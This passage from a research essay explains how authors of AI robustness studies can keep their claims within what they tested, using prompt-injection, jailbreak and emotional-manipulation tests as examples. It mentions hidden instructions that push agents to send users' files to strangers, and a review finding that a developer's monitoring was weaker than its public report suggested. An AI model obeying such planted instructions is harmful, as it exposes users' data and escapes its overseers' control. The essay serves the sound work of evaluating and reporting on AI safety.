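If the next version of Model A can cause the harm 50% of the time and nothing else changes, its risk rises 50-fold, to 2.5%. Making Model B more capable wouldn't raise its risk, because it is already fully able to cause the harm. Someone who knows only that both models are "low risk" can't tell which conclusion will soon be out of date. Anthropic's report lists a related limitation, that capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger.

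The October review is also evidence that withholding information can make a safeguard look better than it is. Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. However, the review relied entirely on that internal report, and Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but did neither.

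A short summary can easily leave out a qualification. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A headline saying that METR agreed with Anthropic would be accurate but would omit the second finding.

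Robustness tests have the same ambiguity, because an agent that ignores a hidden instruction to send someone's files to a stranger gets the same score as one that tries to obey but can't work the email program. This may be one reason weaker models did somewhat better on Ren and colleagues' jailbreak tests, since a garbled answer to a harmful request might not count as a successful attack. A tester can check whether the agent is capable of the attacker's task by having the user openly ask for a harmless version of it. If the agent usually fails at that too, its low attack success rate is weak evidence that a more capable version would resist.

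## How to limit a claim to what was tested

Several groups have written guidance relevant to how much researchers should claim from a robustness result, but most of it is about disclosure, such as giving the model version and the scoring rule. Disclosure helps a careful reader work out what a result covers, but authors can disclose every detail of a test and still write "language models resist manipulation" in the abstract.

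### Guidance about claims

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS requires authors to complete a checklist. In the first item, they have to confirm that the claims in the abstract and introduction match the paper's scope. According to the instructions, the claims should also reflect how far the results are likely to generalise, but there is no explanation of how to work that out.

In 2017, the psychologists Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay proposed that every empirical paper include a statement of "constraints on generality", in which the authors say which people, materials and procedures they expect the finding to apply to, and why. Other researchers can then test that expectation. If the authors expect the same result from any adult and a replication with pensioners fails, they were wrong. In a robustness paper, the statement would name models, tasks, manipulations and settings.

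In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft guidance on language-model benchmarks (AI 800-2) and invited comments until 31 March. The guidance apparently still exists only as a draft. One of its nine practices is called "Report Qualified Claims". *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from The Box Commons, a small organisation that works on AI standards, objects that this practice is aimed at technical readers, although regulators and insurers also rely on test results.

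The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 mainly concerns capabilities, though NIST notes that many of its practices also apply to robustness. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to cover robustness and other aspects of reliability more fully. It also asks that authors qualify their claims by how people will use the system. For example, an agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist a person who checks its work, but not to work alone.

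In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises outside evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, because the definition limits what they can claim afterwards. But the guide doesn't cover interpreting results or adversarial testing, the two subjects a robustness researcher would most need help with.

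### The review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well benchmark papers connect their tests to their claims. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 papers from six leading conferences. They found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures are approximate, because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately.

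Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. The table adds an example of how each could apply to a robustness test.

| Recommendation | Example in a robustness test |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | State whether "social pressure" includes threats |
| Measure only that phenomenon | Check that the model can produce the required answer format |
| Use a representative set of tasks | Draw questions at random from a defined collection |
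| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Name the older model that the attacks were written to beat |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some of the test prompts private |
| Use statistics to compare models | Give an interval for each flip rate |
| Analyse the errors | Read the failures and check the judge's decisions |
| Justify the link between test and phenomenon | Explain why trivia is relevant to medical advice, or drop that claim |

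The first and last recommendations most directly concern the scope of a claim. The others affect whether the evidence is good enough to support it. Robustness comes up mainly in the third, where Bean and colleagues advise testing variations of the same input.

The source of the test questions can limit a claim. Some mathematics exams forbid calculators, so their writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on such an exam doesn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. An accurate claim would be that the model solves exam problems written for people without calculators. Saying that it is good at mathematics would include cases where models are known to struggle.

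### Guidance about disclosure

*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) presents a 27-question form for people who create evaluations. They can say that their evaluation measures robustness or adversarial robustness, among other properties. The form documents the test and what it leaves out, so a reader could compare it with a paper's conclusion, but it doesn't assess that conclusion.

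Gringras and Salahshoor, who audited how often abstracts draw conclusions about AI as a class, propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. Most items concern disclosure, such as the evaluation date and the number of runs, but two concern claims. For item 5, authors state whether they mean to describe the best available models or only a particular tier. Item 13 covers whether the conclusion matches the evidence. No item's title mentions manipulations or a threat model.

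Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject a paper without review if it omits the exact model version, the statement in item 5 or, where relevant, the reasoning mode. They estimate that most papers would need about two extra sentences. The rule would prevent some overclaiming about models, but a paper could meet all three requirements and still generalise from a test of one emotional story to manipulation in general.

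STREAM, another reporting standard, covers developers' tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. It is a useful model for detailed reporting, but it isn't designed for tests of resistance to manipulation.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) presents a website that collects published results and flags missing information, so authors don't have to fill in another form. It covers about 102,000 results. In 96.5% of these, at least one setting needed to repeat the test was missing, usually the limit on answer length or the degree of randomness. Both the developer and an outside group had reported results for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. The developers' reports gave none of the basic settings, and the outside groups' reports gave 16.6% of them on average.

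The median benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in. This figure probably understates what benchmark creators had published, because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching record in the main source of benchmark descriptions. The website has a summary for non-technical readers, with warnings such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The website doesn't check whether authors' conclusions go beyond their results.

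These proposals come with little evidence that they change what authors write or what readers believe. Bordes and colleagues completed their form for three well-known benchmarks, which shows that it is usable. Reuel and colleagues got mostly positive reactions in interviews but have not yet run systematic user studies, and they note that earlier documentation of this kind has not come into wide use. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in 2028, but they accept that they would need a different kind of study to show that the checklist caused any improvement in reporting.

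The six steps below adapt this guidance to robustness claims. Their examples use the invented study from earlier, in which a model answered 200 questions with and without an emotional story, and add more invented details.

### 1. Name the model version, date and settings

Authors should give the exact model version, the dates of the test, and settings such as reasoning mode, tools and randomness. They should also publish the full prompt and the scoring rule, because either can affect the result more than the manipulation being tested.

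In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) asked five small models to sort news stories by topic and short texts by sentiment. When they moved the instruction away from the text it referred to, accuracy fell by 6 to 47 percentage points in all ten combinations of model and task. They point out that papers almost never report the instruction's position.

Karmakar and Chatterjee also found a fault in their own scoring. On a set of science questions, the five models seemed to get only 10% to 20% right when they reasoned before answering. The scoring rule looked for the answer letter at the start of the response or of its last line, but the models often put it elsewhere. With a different rule, the same responses scored 47% to 71%. The researchers could correct the scores without rerunning the models because they had kept the full responses.

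The position of the instruction could matter in the emotion study too. If the story comes between the instruction and the question, accuracy may fall simply because the two are further apart. Inserting a dull story of the same length could check this. Without that check, the paper should describe the result as the effect of adding a story, not the effect of emotion.

Suppose researchers tested Model M 3.2 in March 2026 with reasoning off. They would report all of this in the paper and include the model's name and the test date in the abstract.

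### 2. Name the tasks and manipulations and how they were sampled

A paper should describe its tasks and manipulations concretely enough for a reader to picture an example, because "emotional manipulation" could mean flattery, a threat of suicide or a sad remark. Suppose researchers wrote four stories, about a bereavement, a job loss, an illness and a divorce, then drew 200 questions at random from a bank of 10,000 English trivia questions and attached each story to 50 of them.

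The random draw justifies a statistical inference to the other 9,800 questions but not to other stories, because the authors wrote the four tested stories themselves instead of sampling them from a larger collection. Testing 2,000 questions would make the result for those four stories more precise but would leave the effect of a fifth story almost as uncertain as before.

Researchers should also report what they left out. If they tested ten stories but reported only the four that had the least effect, the model would look more robust than it is. The same applies if they dropped questions after seeing the answers.

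### 3. State the threat model and the effort

In the invented study, the user tells one story, once, and doesn't favour any answer, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who tries one story after another until the model makes a mistake. Authors can state this limit in one sentence.

A study of deliberate attacks should also state what the attacker knew about the system, what tools they had, how many attempts they made and why they stopped. Without these details, "the model resisted prompt injection" could describe an afternoon's work by one student or a month's work by a professional team. Gemini 4 Argon resisted weaker attacking models but not a copy of itself, so a claim about its robustness has to name the attacker.

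Authors should also show that the manipulation works in at least one case. If an attack fails against a defended model, readers need to know whether it succeeds with the defence off. AgentDojo's standard attack on GPT-5 Mini did not. The emotional study could test its stories on several other models. If no model's answers change more than they would if the same question were asked twice, the stories may be too weak to test any model's robustness.

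### 4. Give the bound and the worst case beside the average

The emotional study should report the average change in accuracy with its 95% interval, and the flip rate with its upper bound.

They should also break the 12 flips down by story.

| Story | Correct without the story | Wrong with the story | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 38 | 2 | 5% |
| Illness | 38 | 1 | 3% |
| Divorce | 37 | 2 | 5% |
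| Bereavement | 37 | 7 | 19% |

The bereavement story looks much worse than the others, but the 95% interval for its flip rate is wide, at roughly 9% to 34%. The story was also chosen for attention after the results were known. If all four stories were equally harmful, one of them would still account for at least 7 of the 12 flips about 6% of the time, so the evidence that the bereavement story is worse is suggestive but not strong. The paper should report the figure, explain how the story was selected and, if possible, include a test of that story on new questions.

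In an adversarial study, the worst case usually matters more than the average. According to the researchers at Princeton University, NIST's draft treats measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice. An author who can't estimate the worst case can at least report the highest rate found and the effort it took to find it.

### 5. State which extensions are supported and which are untested

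Readers will apply the result to cases outside the test, so authors should say which of those cases they think it reasonably extends to and give their evidence. This step of the procedure most resembles a constraints-on-generality statement.

| Extension | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Other questions from the same bank | A random sample of 200 | Supported, within the stated interval |
| Other emotional stories | Four stories, which may differ in effect | Weakly supported |
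| Medical or legal questions | None | Untested |
| A user who keeps pleading or argues for an answer | None here, though other models often gave way to pressure | Untested and doubtful |
| Other language models | One model here, and mixed results elsewhere | Not supported |
| Later versions of Model M | None | Untested |

Authors can't list everything they didn't test, and a list of fifty items would be useless to readers. They should name the untested cases that readers are most likely to assume the result covers. To find these, they can show a draft of the abstract to a few people outside the field and ask what they would now trust the model to do.

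### 6. Carry the limits into the title and abstract

Many people read only the title and abstract, and a limit in the last section of a paper won't help them. Suppose that the original abstract claims that "language models are robust to emotional manipulation". A limited version could be:

> In March 2026, we asked Model M 3.2, with reasoning off, 200 English trivia questions, with and without one of four emotional stories. Accuracy was 75% without a story and 74% with one (change −1 point, 95% interval −5.6 to +3.6). Of the 150 questions the model got right without a story, it got 12 wrong with one (8%, 95% upper bound 13%). For the story about a bereavement, it got 7 of 37 such questions wrong. We did not test other models, repeated pleading, or stories that favour a particular answer.

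The revised claim names one model version instead of "language models" because the authors tested no others. It also uses the past tense and gives the date of the test. In the experiments on readers, changing the tense alone did little to narrow what laypeople inferred. But readers can see from the date how old the result is, which matters because the developer may have changed the model since.

The limited claim uses numbers instead of the word "robust". "No effect" would be too strong, because the interval includes a loss of more than five points. The claim includes the flip rate as well as the accuracy because the small change in accuracy hides most of the changes in individual answers. It uses "with a story" instead of "because of a story" because each question was asked only once in each form, and some answers might have changed even without the story.

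The revised claim replaces "emotional manipulation" with four stories attached to trivia questions. The original phrase suggests that someone was trying to push the model towards a wrong answer, but the stories contained no such attempt. The last sentence lists three ways a reader might otherwise extend the claim beyond what was tested.

The title also needs to state the limits. "One language model changed 8% of its correct trivia answers after emotional stories" gives the main result and most of its limits. This helps because journalists and chatbots often shorten abstracts, and they can drop a separate sentence about limitations more easily than a limit that is part of the finding. Chart captions can be just as specific. Anthropic could have replaced "Auto mode protects against prompt injections" with "No attack succeeded in 72 scenarios run ten times each", which is only slightly longer.

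### Too many hedges

Authors who worry about overclaiming sometimes hedge every part of a sentence:

> We found tentative evidence that some language models may be somewhat resilient to some kinds of emotional content in certain contexts.

A claim limited only to "certain contexts" is safe only because almost no result could contradict it. It would be just as true if the flip rate were 1% or 50%. A buyer can't learn from it which model was tested or what the contexts were. It may not even prevent false confidence, because a hurried reader may still conclude that language models are resilient. Readers in one experiment also found hedged conclusions slightly less credible.

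The limited abstract contains no "may" or "suggest", yet it claims far less about language models in general. The authors know how many models they tested, so they don't need to write "some". Writers can check a claim by asking what result would have made it false. If someone repeated the test on the same version and found that 40% of correct answers changed, that result would count against the limited abstract but not against the hedged sentence.

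Words such as "may" are still useful when the authors are uncertain about something specific. For example, "The bereavement story may be more harmful than the others" is a good sentence if the figures are given with it.

### The limitations section of a real paper

Karmakar and Chatterjee's study (May 2026, revised December) has an unusually clear limitations section. It begins by listing what they tested: 15 open-weight models, five English benchmarks, five versions of each prompt, two ways of asking a model how confident it was, and one set of software for running the models. They conclude that their results support claims about how evaluation choices affect reliability findings "in this setting", but not about what causes the differences between models.

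The paper also lists settings that weren't tested, including open-ended writing, long documents, code, other languages and interactive use. It treats some findings as more likely than others to hold elsewhere. For example, the models were overconfident with both ways of asking about confidence, but the size of the effect depended on the wording. These details help a reader decide which results to rely on, unlike a general warning that "results may vary".

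The second half of the title, "A Multi-Variant Reliability Audit of Language Models", is too broad because the models had at most 8 billion parameters. The abstract is more specific, as it mentions 15 open-weight models and ends with a conclusion about small language models. But it states that moving the instruction left scores on the two reasoning benchmarks "unchanged", when the measured changes ranged from about −6 to +4 points. "We found no consistent effect on the two reasoning benchmarks" would have been accurate.

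Karmakar and Chatterjee also report in their abstract that a model's size doesn't reliably predict how stable its accuracy is when the prompt changes. They measured instability as the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy across four prompt versions. On the sentiment task, the correlation between size and instability was +0.26 across ten models. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.4 to +0.8, so the data are consistent with larger models tending to be more stable or much less stable.

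The individual results support the more modest claim that a larger model can be much less stable than a smaller one. On the same task, accuracy varied by 8 points for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and by 50 points for one with 7.2 billion. A buyer therefore shouldn't use size as a substitute for testing. In the body of the paper, Karmakar and Chatterjee draw this conclusion and limit it to models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, a limit that would also have fitted into the abstract.

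### What evidence supports a wider claim

A reader could reasonably object that narrow claims are useless. A hospital manager wants to know whether next year's version of a model will give safe advice to frightened patients. No published study will have tested exactly that, and the manager isn't interested in how Model M 3.2 answered trivia questions in March.

The manager therefore has to extrapolate even from a broad claim, which only makes the extrapolation harder to see. From the limited abstract, the manager can tell that nobody tested medical questions and can ask the supplier for that test. The objection is right that authors shouldn't just describe their data. They usually know more than the manager about which differences matter, so they should say where they think the result is likely to extend. They can also collect evidence for a wider claim, and the evidence they need depends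 on which direction they want to extend it.

To extend a claim to more models, authors have to test more models. Suppose they choose n models independently from some population and all n show the same pattern, such as a flip rate below 10%. The formula for a test with no failures then gives a lower bound on the share of models in that population that have the pattern:

95% lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

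| Independent models tested, all with the pattern | 95% lower bound on the share with the pattern |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

Testing one model supports almost no claim about other models. Five models that all show the same result are just enough to support a claim about "most models", as long as they are independent. Models from one developer usually aren't, because they share training data and methods. De Marez and colleagues found the same broad order of manipulations in 52 of 56 models. If those models were independent, the lower bound on the share of all models with that order would be about 84%. But they came from only six families. If models within a family always behaved alike, the study would have six independent observations, and the lower bound would be only 61% even if all six agreed.

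The emotional study would need many more stories to support a claim about more manipulations, preferably from several writers or from real conversations. Researchers could then estimate how much the flip rate varies from story to story. NIST uses a statistical model to estimate how AI models would do on questions outside a benchmark and to separate the sources of variation in their scores. A similar analysis of stories could give an interval for the effect of a new one, but with only four stories, that interval would probably be too wide to be useful.

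More data of the same kind may not show whether a narrow claim or a wide one is right, so it is better to test a case where the two predict different results. If Model M ignores anything irrelevant to the question, it should also ignore a long, dull story. If it ignores emotion in general, it should keep its answer when a grieving user says that a wrong answer would comfort them. Researchers should write down their prediction before running the test. A wide claim that passes several such tests deserves much more confidence than one that only fits the original data.

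Claims about attackers are harder to extend beyond what was tested, because a random sample of attacks is weak evidence about the worst case. It is better evidence if skilled attackers who know how the defence works repeatedly fail to break it, but only about attackers with similar skills and resources. Limits on what the system can access give the strongest support, because they apply even to attacks that were not tested, provided that the access control works.

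One reliable example is enough to show that a model can fail, but estimating how often it fails requires a proper sample.

To justify the claim that "language models are robust to emotional manipulation", authors would need to test models from many developers on several kinds of task, using stories that people chose because they seemed likely to sway the models. The evidence so far suggests the claim is false for at least one kind of task, since emotional wording made most of the models that Shin and colleagues tested more encouraging about drastic decisions.
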